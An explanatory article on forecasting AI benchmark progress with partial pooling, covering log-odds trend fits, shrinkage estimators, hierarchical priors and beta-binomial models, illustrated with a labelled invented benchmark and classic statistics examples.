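# Partial pooling across benchmarks to forecast sparse or new AI capabilities

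## Why a benchmark with few results is hard to forecast

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating many related quantities together. Each quantity gets its own estimate, but the method pulls that estimate toward the group's average, and pulls it further when there are few data behind it. Statisticians use it to compare schools with few pupils or counties with few measurements. Forecasters can also apply it to AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that gives an AI system a score between 0% and 100%. They extrapolate these scores to estimate when AI systems will be able to do things like repair software or carry out research. The benchmarks that matter most for this are often new, and a new benchmark has too few results to support its own trend line. Results from other benchmarks might improve the forecast or mislead it, so the question is when borrowing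 from them works better than fitting each benchmark alone.

### The life of a benchmark

Scores on a typical benchmark start near the bottom, rise steeply and then level off. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, went through these stages in about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from random guessing, and that GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when the exam came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading AI systems have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can hardly go higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

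Researchers call a benchmark in this last state saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top AI systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and lie near the highest level observed. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, about 43% were already saturated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the five best AI systems lie within 1.3 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The same five differ by 9.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

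Saturated benchmarks leave little to forecast, so forecasters turn to their replacements. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their AI systems. At least one AI system had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024.

The replacement benchmarks are designed to start with low scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best AI systems score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch, so that it stays useful for longer. According to Lee, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4% at its launch in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. With gains this fast, a forecaster who waits for plenty of results may find that much of the rise is over.

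A benchmark can also have few results because it is expensive to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI systems spend weeks at a time rebuilding existing programs from scratch. Few groups can afford many runs of that length. A benchmark is sparse if it has few results for either reason.

### The separate fit

The usual way to forecast a benchmark uses that benchmark's results and no others. This is a separate fit. It rests on a change of scale, from the score to its log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

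ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2, and 90% has +2.2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 2% to 5% adds 0.95 to the log-odds, more than twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. If a score follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve over time, its log-odds follow a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend.

The forecaster first lists the AI systems by release date and keeps only those that set a record, because the goal is to forecast what the best AI system can do at a given time. The forecaster then converts the record scores to log-odds, fits a straight line through them against release date, and finds the date when the line reaches the score of interest. The slope is the growth rate, the yearly change in the log-odds of the best score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use this fit as one of the six forecasting methods they compare,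 setting the maximum score at 100% for nearly every benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also works in log-odds, but uses the AI system's size as well as its release date.

The straight line is an assumption, and a few results are barely enough to test it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three kinds of curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, with between 7 and 10 points each. The logistic curve fitted best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, though all three fitted almost equally well for MMLU. A straight line in the raw score fitted best for two mathematics benchmarks. The Gompertz curve, a lopsided S, fitted best for the coding benchmark HumanEval, but it levelled off at 104%, above the maximum possible score.

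### An invented example

Suppose a new benchmark has 100 tasks, and the best score was 2% at launch, 5% after four months and 10% after eight months. In log-odds, these scores are −3.89, −2.94 and −2.20.

With three equally spaced points, the least-squares slope depends only on the first and the last. The log-odds rose by 1.69 in eight months, or two-thirds of a year, so the growth rate is about 2.5 a year. To reach 50%, the log-odds must rise another 2.2 from the latest score. At that rate, this takes a little over ten months, which puts the date around month 18.

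The growth rate is uncertain, though, even if the straight line is exactly right. The 100 tasks are a sample of the tasks the designers could have written, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert it to log-odds, divide by p(1 − p), which gives

1 / √(n·p·(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.71 for the score of 2% and 0.33 for the score of 10%. The standard error of the difference between them is √(0.71² + 0.33²), or about 0.79. Dividing by two-thirds of a year gives a standard error of about 1.2 for the growth rate, nearly half the estimate.

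The calculation treats the three scores as independent, but every AI system attempts the same 100 tasks, so part of the error cancels. If each record-holder solved everything its predecessor had solved, the standard error would be about 1.0. Other errors increase the uncertainty. For example, developers put different amounts of effort into getting a good score, and the formula leaves that out.

The table shows what a standard error of 1.2 does to the forecast, starting from the latest score of 10%.

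| Growth rate per year | Position in the range | Time from the latest result to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | upper end of the 95% range | 5 months |
| 3.7 | one standard error above | 7 months |
| 2.5 | estimate | 10 months |
| 1.4 | one standard error below | 19 months |
| 0.2 | lower end of the 95% range | about 10 years |

The range is lopsided because the waiting time is 2.2 divided by the growth rate, so it becomes very long as the growth rate nears zero. A real forecast by Pimpale and colleagues has the same shape. They forecast when AI systems would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research engineering for which they had scores from eight AI systems. Their best guess was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval was this wide even though they used outside information, by first forecasting a general rating of AI systems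 based on human votes and then converting that rating into RE-Bench scores.

### Why early scores are such weak evidence

Three points are few anywhere on the curve, but they are least informative near the bottom. By the formula above, a score of 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, against 0.71 for a score of 2%. It would take nearly 1,300 tasks at 2% to match the precision of 100 tasks at 50%. In the invented example, the score of 2% means that the first AI system solved two tasks. If it had solved one, the estimated growth rate would be 3.6, and the forecast would reach 50% about seven months after the latest result. If it had solved three, the rate would be 1.9, and the forecast would take about fourteen months to reach 50%. A score of zero, which is common on hard new benchmarks, has no finite log-odds, so the forecaster has to drop it or adjust it by some rule.

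The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early scores. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examined forecasts from S-shaped curves in fields such as epidemics and oil production. It found that early data reveal a good deal about the initial growth rate but very little about the level at which growth stops or the turning point, where the curve is steepest. Far below its ceiling L, a logistic curve with growth rate k and turning point t₀ is nearly the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)), so a higher ceiling with a later turning point can give nearly the same early scores as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. The separate fit avoids this problem only by fixing the ceiling at 100%. A curve with a ceiling of 60% fits the three invented scores just as closely but reaches 50% about four months later.

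*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post, uses a simulation to show how severe this problem can be. The simulation drew 16 points with a little noise from the left tail of a known logistic curve, then used standard software to try to recover the curve. The software found no solution, even when the points reached up to the middle of the curve. It gave usable estimates of the ceiling only once the points extended well past the middle. A reader then tried 10,000 points from the left tail, which fixed the growth rate closely but left the ceiling and midpoint poorly determined. The reader added that the left tail is enough to locate the midpoint if the ceiling and growth rate are already known.

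The best argument for looking at other benchmarks is that they may help estimate the growth rate, which accounts for most of the uncertainty. In the invented example, if the forecaster knew that the growth rate was exactly 2.5, the three scores would determine when scores reach 50% to within about three months either way.

A forecast made from low percentages can still be accurate. *How maths can help you get ahead s curve* describes a projection of the Omicron variant's share of COVID-19 cases that used the same straight line in log-odds and was made when that share was below 2%. The projection matched the later timing well. But epidemiologists had far more cases to count than a benchmark has tasks, and a variant's share can plausibly reach 100%.

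David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is an early study of this problem in AI. Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used in training, whereas later work often uses release date. According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, Owen could predict performance over the whole collection but not on individual tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) cite Owen for the point that forecasts are especially hard before a score reaches the steep part of its curve. They had a similar problem estimating the difficulty of 38 benchmarks. Most results on the newest benchmarks lay on the flat part of the curve, so those estimates were much less certain and, they think, somewhat too high.

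### Three ways to treat the other benchmarks

A forecaster can fit each benchmark separately, estimating its growth rate only from its own results. Statisticians call this no pooling. It works well when a benchmark has plenty of results, since data from other benchmarks can't distort the estimate, but with few results the estimate follows the noise. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Models are Exciting* gives the example of a runner in their fifties with five results from an annual ten-mile race. A line fitted to those five times shows the runner getting faster with age, and extending it to age 62 predicts a time below 75 minutes, even though almost all of the other 35 runners in the data had slowed down.

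Complete pooling goes to the opposite extreme and gives all benchmarks one common growth rate. The sparse benchmark's own scores then determine only the starting height of its line. The common rate is precise because it is estimated from many results, but it is wrong for every benchmark that truly rises faster or slower than the rest. Complete pooling can also miss a pattern that most of the group shares. In the textbook's race example, a single line fitted to all 252 results, ignoring who had run them, was almost flat, although most of the runners were getting slower.

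Partial pooling gives each benchmark its own growth rate but treats these rates as draws from a common distribution. The statistical model estimates the average and spread of that distribution from the same data. If a benchmark has many results, its estimated growth rate stays close to what its own data would give, but if it has few, the estimate moves toward the average. The size of this shift depends on how uncertain the benchmark's own estimate is and how much growth rates really differ between benchmarks. Benchmarks can also share a single scale of ability, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

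Forecasters usually describe partial pooling in Bayesian terms. A prior is a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of a quantity is before we look at the data. The course notes *Hierarchical Models*, for example, use a wide prior for a baseball player's batting average, with 95% of the probability between 0.7% and 99.3%. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior's probability. With a very wide prior, the posterior for the invented benchmark's growth rate is roughly a bell curve centred on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.2 to 4.9. Partial pooling replaces the wide prior with a narrower one based on the other benchmarks.

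Partial pooling has improved predictions outside AI. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, compared the three approaches on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. One county had only two measurements, and its separate fit gave an implausibly high average. Gelman removed houses one at a time and predicted each from the rest. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.86 for separate fits, 0.84 for complete pooling and 0.79 for partial pooling. When Gelman removed whole counties, partial pooling's advantage over complete pooling grew, with errors of 0.40 and 0.50 respectively, and separate fits could not make predictions. Forecasting benchmarks is harder because the radon survey sampled its houses at random and Gelman was filling gaps within the data, whereas a forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the data.

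## How partial pooling shrinks estimates, and by how much

The statistical model behind partial pooling is called a hierarchical model. If its distributions are normal (bell-shaped), a short formula gives how far each estimate moves toward the group's average.

### The two-level normal model

Let θ be a benchmark's true growth rate and y the estimate from its separate fit. At the first level, y has a normal distribution around θ with standard error s. At the second level, θ has a normal distribution around the group mean μ with standard deviation τ, the between-benchmark spread. In symbols,

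y ~ N(θ, s²) and θ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Suppose for now that the forecaster knows μ, τ and s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of θ is proportional to the product of the two normal densities, which is proportional to

exp[−(y − θ)²/(2s²) − (θ − μ)²/(2τ²)].

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal. Collecting the terms in θ² and θ shows that its variance is 1/(1/s² + 1/τ²) and its mean is

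(y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

This is an average of the benchmark's own estimate and the group mean, in which the more precise of the two counts for more. Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² gives the usual form:

pooled estimate = μ + w(y − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The posterior standard deviation is s√w, where w is the fraction of the raw estimate's distance from the group mean that remains after shrinkage.

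CARES Blog's *Plotting distributions of site-level impact estimates* points out that noisy estimates vary more than the true values behind them, because their variance is τ² + s². So w is the fraction of that variance that comes from real differences. If w is 0.2 and an estimate is 1.0 above the group mean, on average 0.8 of that gap is noise.

If τ is zero, the benchmarks do not differ, so w is zero and every benchmark gets the group mean, which is complete pooling. If τ is much larger than s, w is close to 1 and the pooled estimate is close to the separate fit. If τ equals s, the pooled estimate is halfway between the separate fit and the group mean.

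### The invented benchmark

The separate fit for the invented benchmark gave a growth rate of 2.5 a year with a standard error of 1.2. Suppose that growth rates across benchmarks have a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6 (these numbers are invented too). Then

w = 0.36 / (0.36 + 1.44) = 0.2,

and the pooled growth rate is 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.7. Its standard deviation is 1.2 × √0.2, or about 0.54, less than half of what it was. Starting from the latest score of 10%, a rate of 1.7 reaches 50% after about 15 months, whereas the separate fit took ten. The 95% interval for the waiting time now runs from about 10 months to 3.4 years. Before pooling, it ran from 5 months to about ten years.

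The benchmark's own data get more weight as results come in. The table is based on the assumptions that a new record arrives every four months and that the log-odds keep rising at 2.5 a year.

| Results so far | Latest score | Standard error of separate fit | w | Pooled growth rate | Its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
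| 5 | 37% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 2.1 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.30 |

The weight rises quickly because each new result adds a point, lengthens the period the line covers, and lies nearer the middle of the scale, where scores are more informative. In practice it would probably rise more slowly, because these standard errors include only the error from sampling tasks. Most of the rise happens by the sixth result, though, so pooling helps most in the first year or so.

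### The James–Stein theorem

The formula assumes that the true values come from a normal distribution, but shrinkage can reduce error even without that assumption. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) showed that the obvious way of estimating several means at once is not the best possible. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gave a simple estimator that beats it.

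Suppose there are k independent measurements X₁, …, X_k. Each has a normal distribution with its own unknown mean θᵢ and a known variance, which we can take to be 1. The obvious estimate of each θᵢ is Xᵢ, and the expected total squared error of these estimates is k. Let S be the sum of the Xᵢ². The theorem states that if k is at least 3, the estimates

(1 − (k − 2)/S) · Xᵢ

have a smaller expected total squared error for every possible set of true means. The exact value is

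k − (k − 2)² · E[1/(k − 2 + 2N)],

where N is a Poisson random variable with mean Σθᵢ²/2. This equals 2 when all the true means are zero and climbs toward k as they move away from zero. With only one or two means, no estimator does at least as well as the obvious one everywhere and better somewhere.

The estimates can shrink toward any point chosen in advance, not only zero. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, connect the theorem to the two-level model. If the true means come from a normal distribution with variance τ² around the chosen point, and S is the sum of the measurements' squared distances from that point, then (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²). This equals 1 − w when s is 1, so the James–Stein estimator is the pooling formula with the weight estimated from the data. To shrink toward the average of the measurements,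 Efron and Morris replace k − 2 with k − 3, which requires at least four means.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error, with every member counted equally. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, notes that it fails if any one member's error matters even twice as much as the average of the others. It therefore fails for a forecaster who wants to know about one sparse benchmark.

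The estimator also requires all the measurements to have the same variance, but measurements from benchmarks with different numbers of results don't. According to Morris, versions that keep the guarantee with unequal variances have to shrink precise estimates more than noisy ones. Morris calls this pattern absurd, and the two-level model does the opposite. So the case for pooling benchmarks rests mainly on the two-level model being roughly right. The theorem shows only that pooling can sometimes improve estimates even when the model is wrong.

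When errors are unequal, the two-level model shrinks noisy estimates more than precise ones. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They estimated how far each city's rate was above or below the rate expected for its mix of ages. The city with the highest raw estimate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points. Pooling reduced its estimate to 3.5% and moved it to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest raw estimate was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of 4 points, and pooling reduced its estimate only to 19%.

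### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris also tested shrinkage on 18 major league baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his batting average (the share of at-bats that end in a hit) for the rest of it. After they transformed the data to give every player the same variance, the James–Stein formula kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average.

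The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. Shrinkage improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players and made three worse. The table shows these three and Thurman Munson, whose shrunken estimate was still the furthest off.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
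| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente because they knew from earlier seasons that he was an exceptional hitter, and they expected shrinkage to do less well for him. The players were therefore not exchangeable, meaning that something known in advance set one apart from the rest. Clemente's shrunken estimate of .290 was only slightly further from the truth than his raw average of .400.

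Efron and Morris show that partial pooling can raise a single member's expected squared error to about k/4 times that of its unpooled estimate, where k is the number of members, or roughly 4.6 times with 18 players. They suggest capping how far any estimate can move. One version of the cap lowers the worst case from 4.6 to 1.5 and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error. It gave Clemente .351, close to the true value, but it increased the error for Munson, whose estimate needed more shrinkage than the cap allowed.

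Morris later tested intervals on the same 18 players. The usual 95% intervals contained the true value for 17 players, while the intervals based on shrinkage contained it for all 18 and were 37% shorter. Morris also lists other applications, including incomes in small areas, law school admissions, insurance rates and false fire alarms, and reports that shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional method in each. The list contains only documented successes, so it can't show how often shrinkage fails.

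### When pooling makes an estimate worse

The two-level model shows which members lose. Suppose a benchmark's true growth rate is at distance d from the group mean. The separate fit has an expected squared error of s². The pooled estimate has less random error, w²s², but it also has a bias of (1 − w)d toward the mean, so its expected squared error is w²s² + (1 − w)²d². Setting the two equal and simplifying shows that pooling helps when

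d² < s² + 2τ².

For the invented benchmark, the limit is √(1.44 + 0.72), or about 1.5, so pooling helps if the true growth rate lies between about 0 and 3. If growth rates follow a normal distribution with a spread of 0.6, only about 1.4% of benchmarks fall outside that range.

Now suppose the true rate is 3.5. The separate fit has a typical error of 1.2, while the pooled estimate averages 1.9 and has a typical error of 1.6. The pooled standard deviation is still 0.54, since it depends only on s and τ, and the pooled 95% interval would contain 3.5 only about one time in a hundred. The separate fit is very uncertain, but its 95% interval would still contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

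The total error for the group can hide such a failure. If 20 benchmarks are close to the mean and one is far above it, pooling can greatly reduce the total error while missing the fast-rising benchmark, which may matter most if it measures a dangerous capability.

### Estimating the spread from eight schools

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows τ. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from the data, which is the hardest part of the method. A simple estimate of τ² is the observed variance of the estimates minus their average squared standard error, since the observed variance is τ² + s². If the result is negative, the estimate of τ is zero.

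The standard example comes from *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981), which analysed coaching programmes for the verbal part of the SAT, a US college admissions test scored from 200 to 800. Eight schools each ran a randomized experiment, and each school's effect came from a regression that adjusted for students' earlier test scores (*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, 2021). There was no prior reason to think that one programme worked better than another, according to the textbook passage quoted in RDocumentation's *Rubin1981*. The last two columns of the table give the results of the pooling formula for two values of τ.

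| School | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | Pooled, τ = 0 | Pooled, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8 | 9 |

The eight estimates have a variance of 109, but the average squared standard error is 166. They vary less than chance alone would usually produce, so the simple and maximum-likelihood estimates of τ are both zero. Taken literally, a τ of zero means that all eight programmes had the same effect, about 8 points, with a standard error of about 4.

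A point estimate of τ = 0 makes the estimates for all the schools equal and removes all uncertainty about differences between them. The data don't justify that conclusion, because the likelihood at τ = 10 is still about 40% of its peak at zero, and the pooled effects at τ = 10 range from 3 to 14 points.

With few groups, the estimated spread between them is often zero, even if the true spread, τ, is large. Suppose there are eight benchmarks, each growth rate has a standard error of 0.6, and τ is also 0.6. The simple estimate of τ² would have a standard error of 0.38, more than the true value of 0.36, and it would be zero or negative about one time in six. With 50 benchmarks, the standard error would fall to about 0.15.

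Errors in τ affect the forecast. Raising τ from 0.3 to 1.2 moves the invented benchmark's pooled growth rate from about 1.6 to 2.0 and its standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.85. The forecast also depends on the standard errors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling* quotes a textbook that treats them as known in the schools example because each school had more than thirty students. A standard error estimated from a benchmark with only three results is much less precise.

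### Empirical Bayes and full Bayes

*Hierarchical Models* describes three ways to handle quantities like μ and τ: fix them in advance, use point estimates from the data (empirical Bayes), or give them probability distributions of their own (full Bayes).

Empirical Bayes is simple, and with many groups it gives nearly the same answer as full Bayes. With few groups, plain empirical Bayes is overconfident because it treats the estimates of μ and τ as exact. The invented benchmark's standard deviation of 0.54 has this problem. It would rise only to 0.56 if μ had a standard error of 0.2, but to 0.67 if τ were equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.2.

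Morris proposes corrections that avoid a full Bayesian calculation. One widens the intervals, especially for members far from the average, where an error in w matters most. Another reduces the shrinkage, because plugging in an estimate of τ² tends to shrink estimates too much. With k groups and one estimated mean, this second correction multiplies 1 − w by (k − 3)/(k − 1). For the eight schools the factor is 5/7, so each school keeps two-sevenths of its distance from the mean even though the estimate of τ is zero. School A's effect would be about 13 or 14 points instead of 8.

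A full Bayesian analysis averages the pooled estimates over all plausible values of τ, giving more weight to the more probable ones. For the eight schools, this gives median estimates between about 5 and 10 points. School A's is about 10, with a 95% interval from a little below zero to nearly 30. The programmes may well have similar effects, but one could still have a large effect.

### Priors for the spread

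A fully Bayesian analysis needs a prior for τ, and with few groups the choice of prior can determine the estimates. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared several priors on the eight-schools data. A uniform prior, which treats all values of τ as equally plausible, worked well. Most of the posterior for τ lay below 20 points, with a small tail above.

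Inverse-gamma priors on τ² did much worse, although they were popular because they are computationally convenient and look uninformative. One of them put most of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5. The data provide little evidence about which values in that range are right, so the posterior largely matched the prior, and the estimates shrank more. A supposedly vaguer version had an even sharper peak near zero. The data could not correct this because, as Gelman points out, they can never rule out a spread of zero.

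The uniform prior also fails when there are too few groups. Gelman repeated the analysis with only the first three schools, and the posterior for τ had a very long tail of unrealistically high values, which leads to too little shrinkage. With one or two groups, the uniform prior gives no usable posterior. Gelman recommends starting with the uniform prior for five or more groups and suggests a half-Cauchy prior for fewer. The half-Cauchy is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so it discourages extreme values without excluding them. Its scale should be somewhat larger than the spread the analyst expects. For the three schools, Gelman used a scale of 25 points, which removed most of the unrealistic tail.

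Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. A later post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favours a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which falls off faster than the half-Cauchy. For growth rates, that prior would put 95% of its probability on a spread below about 2. The post also describes priors that prevent a point estimate of τ from being exactly zero, which would help a forecaster who wants to keep using empirical Bayes.

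## Pooling growth rates across benchmarks

The pooling formula uses two numbers from each benchmark, the growth rate from its separate fit and the standard error of that rate. When a benchmark has only three low scores, both are rough, and a score of zero can't be used to calculate either because its log-odds are undefined. A hierarchical growth-curve model avoids the problem by working from the number of tasks solved. It estimates all the growth rates, their mean and their spread in a single fit.

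### From tasks solved to a shared distribution

Let yᵢⱼ be the number of tasks that AI system i solves on benchmark j, which has nⱼ tasks. In its basic form, the statistical model has three lines:

yᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + kⱼ·tᵢⱼ

kⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

The first line treats a score as the result of nⱼ attempts, each with probability pᵢⱼ of success. The second is the S-curve, written as a straight line in log-odds. Here tᵢⱼ is the AI system's release date in years after the benchmark's launch, aⱼ is the level at launch, and kⱼ is the growth rate. The curve reaches its midpoint of 50% at time −aⱼ/kⱼ. The third line gives the growth rates a normal distribution with mean μ and between-benchmark spread τ. Only this line connects the benchmarks with one another.

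The forecaster gives μ and each aⱼ a wide prior and gives τ a half-normal or half-Cauchy prior. Software draws thousands of sets of parameters from the posterior. Each set gives a date, (L − aⱼ)/kⱼ, at which the benchmark reaches a target score with log-odds L. The median of these dates is a better forecast than the mean, because a few sets with growth rates near zero give dates centuries away.

A normal distribution also allows negative growth rates, although a record score cannot fall. With a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, fewer than 1% of growth rates would be negative, but with a spread of 1.2 about 11% would be. Modeling ln kⱼ as normally distributed instead keeps every rate above zero.

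In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar equation to more than 4,000 AI systems on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They related scores to the AI systems' size, whereas a forecaster would relate them to time. They let both level and slope vary with the benchmark, the AI system's architecture, who submitted it and how it was tuned. They divided the square of the average slope by that square plus the variance of the slopes and got 0.53, which means the standard deviation of the slopes was almost as large as the average slope. The same ratio for the invented growth rates is 0.86. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Hardy and colleagues' slopes also vary for reasons other than the benchmark, but theirs suggests that an average slope can hide large differences. They also tried to estimate the correlation between levels and slopes,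 but found that the data could not support the extra parameters. A forecaster with only a few benchmarks should probably leave that correlation out too.

### Counts, including zeros

If an AI system has probability p of solving each of 100 tasks, the probability that it solves none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% when p is 1% and 5% when p is 3%, so a score of zero is good evidence that the true rate is below about 3%.

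Scores of zero also help to estimate growth. Suppose an older AI system, released four months before launch, is tested on the invented benchmark and solves nothing. If the true level at launch was 2%, the probability of a zero is 41% when the growth rate is 2.5 and 18% when it is 0.5. The zero therefore favours the faster rate by more than two to one.

The binomial likelihood also gives less weight to the noisiest scores. For the invented benchmark, with 2, 5 and 10 tasks solved, the estimated growth rate is still 2.5, but its standard error is 1.1 instead of the 1.2 from the simple calculation. The pooled rate is still 1.7. More generally, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that normal approximations give inadequate error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks, including many of the expensive ones.

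### Extra variation between runs

The binomial distribution assumes that once we know p, success on one task is independent of success on the others. That is too optimistic. A better prompt or better tools can raise an AI system's results on many tasks at once, so real scores scatter around the S-curve more than the binomial allows. The usual remedy is the beta-binomial distribution, in which each AI system's success probability is itself a random draw centred on the curve:

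yᵢⱼ ~ BetaBinomial(nⱼ, κpᵢⱼ, κ(1 − pᵢⱼ)).

The concentration κ controls how close the draws stay to the curve. The variance of the count is the binomial variance multiplied by (κ + n)/(κ + 1), which is close to 1 when κ is very large. With n = 100 tasks and κ = 100, the variance nearly doubles. For the invented benchmark, this would raise the standard error of the growth rate from 1.2 to 1.7 and lower the pooled rate from 1.7 to 1.6. Adding tasks reduces the variance of the score, but never below p(1 − p)/(κ + 1).

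Recent evidence suggests that this extra variation is large. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) found that the beta-binomial fitted results markedly better than the binomial on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. Using the beta-binomial hardly changed the ranking of the AI systems, but it showed that the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the beta-binomial fitted better on GAIA, another agent benchmark.

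*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI systems on finding 95 known security flaws, with four attempts at each. It compared statistical models by expected log predictive density, a measure of how well each model predicts data left out of the fit. The beta-binomial versions outperformed the binomial versions by more than 100 points, several times the uncertainty in the difference. Repeated attempts at the same flaw tended to succeed or fail together.

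*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed five runs each of 16 AI systems on 99 coding problems. For the typical system, about three-quarters of the variance came from differences between problems, so even unlimited reruns would remove only the remaining quarter or so.

Most of this evidence concerns repeated attempts at the same tasks, but κ in a growth-curve model describes how far whole scores scatter around a trend. The studies are therefore a good reason to include κ, but they don't give its value. Three scores are too few to estimate it, so κ for a sparse benchmark has to come from benchmarks with longer records.

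### Floors and ceilings

On a multiple-choice benchmark, an AI system that knows nothing still gets some answers right. If some questions are faulty, even a perfect AI system may lose marks. The growth-curve model can allow for both by replacing the plain S-curve with

pᵢⱼ = cⱼ + (dⱼ − cⱼ)·rᵢⱼ,

where cⱼ is the floor, dⱼ is the ceiling and rᵢⱼ follows the S-curve from 0 to 1. The growth rate is then the yearly change in the log-odds of r.

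Ignoring the floor can badly distort the growth rate. If the best score on an exam with four options per question rises from 30% to 40%, the raw log-odds increase by 0.44. With a floor of 25%, r rises from 6.7% to 20%, and its log-odds increase by 1.25, nearly three times as much.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted a curve with a floor and a ceiling to individual questions, using answers from 114 AI systems. The ceiling is the probability that an arbitrarily strong AI system gives the answer marked as correct. Most fitted ceilings were almost exactly 1, while a small group was almost exactly 0, often because the marked answer was wrong. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings, so it is roughly the share of questions that a strong AI system can get right. Land and Bikel also note that the floor can be below chance if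 a wrong option is especially tempting.

Epoch AI makes a simpler correction before fitting its index of AI capabilities. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score, or ceiling, counts as 1. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors, which puts the ceiling at 57%. A score of 50% was therefore 88% of the ceiling. If the invented benchmark had a ceiling of 57%, the pooled forecast would reach 50% after about two years, compared with 15.5 months if the ceiling is 100%. A ceiling of 94% would add less than half a month.

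When Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so forecasters have to start again with few results on the corrected benchmark.

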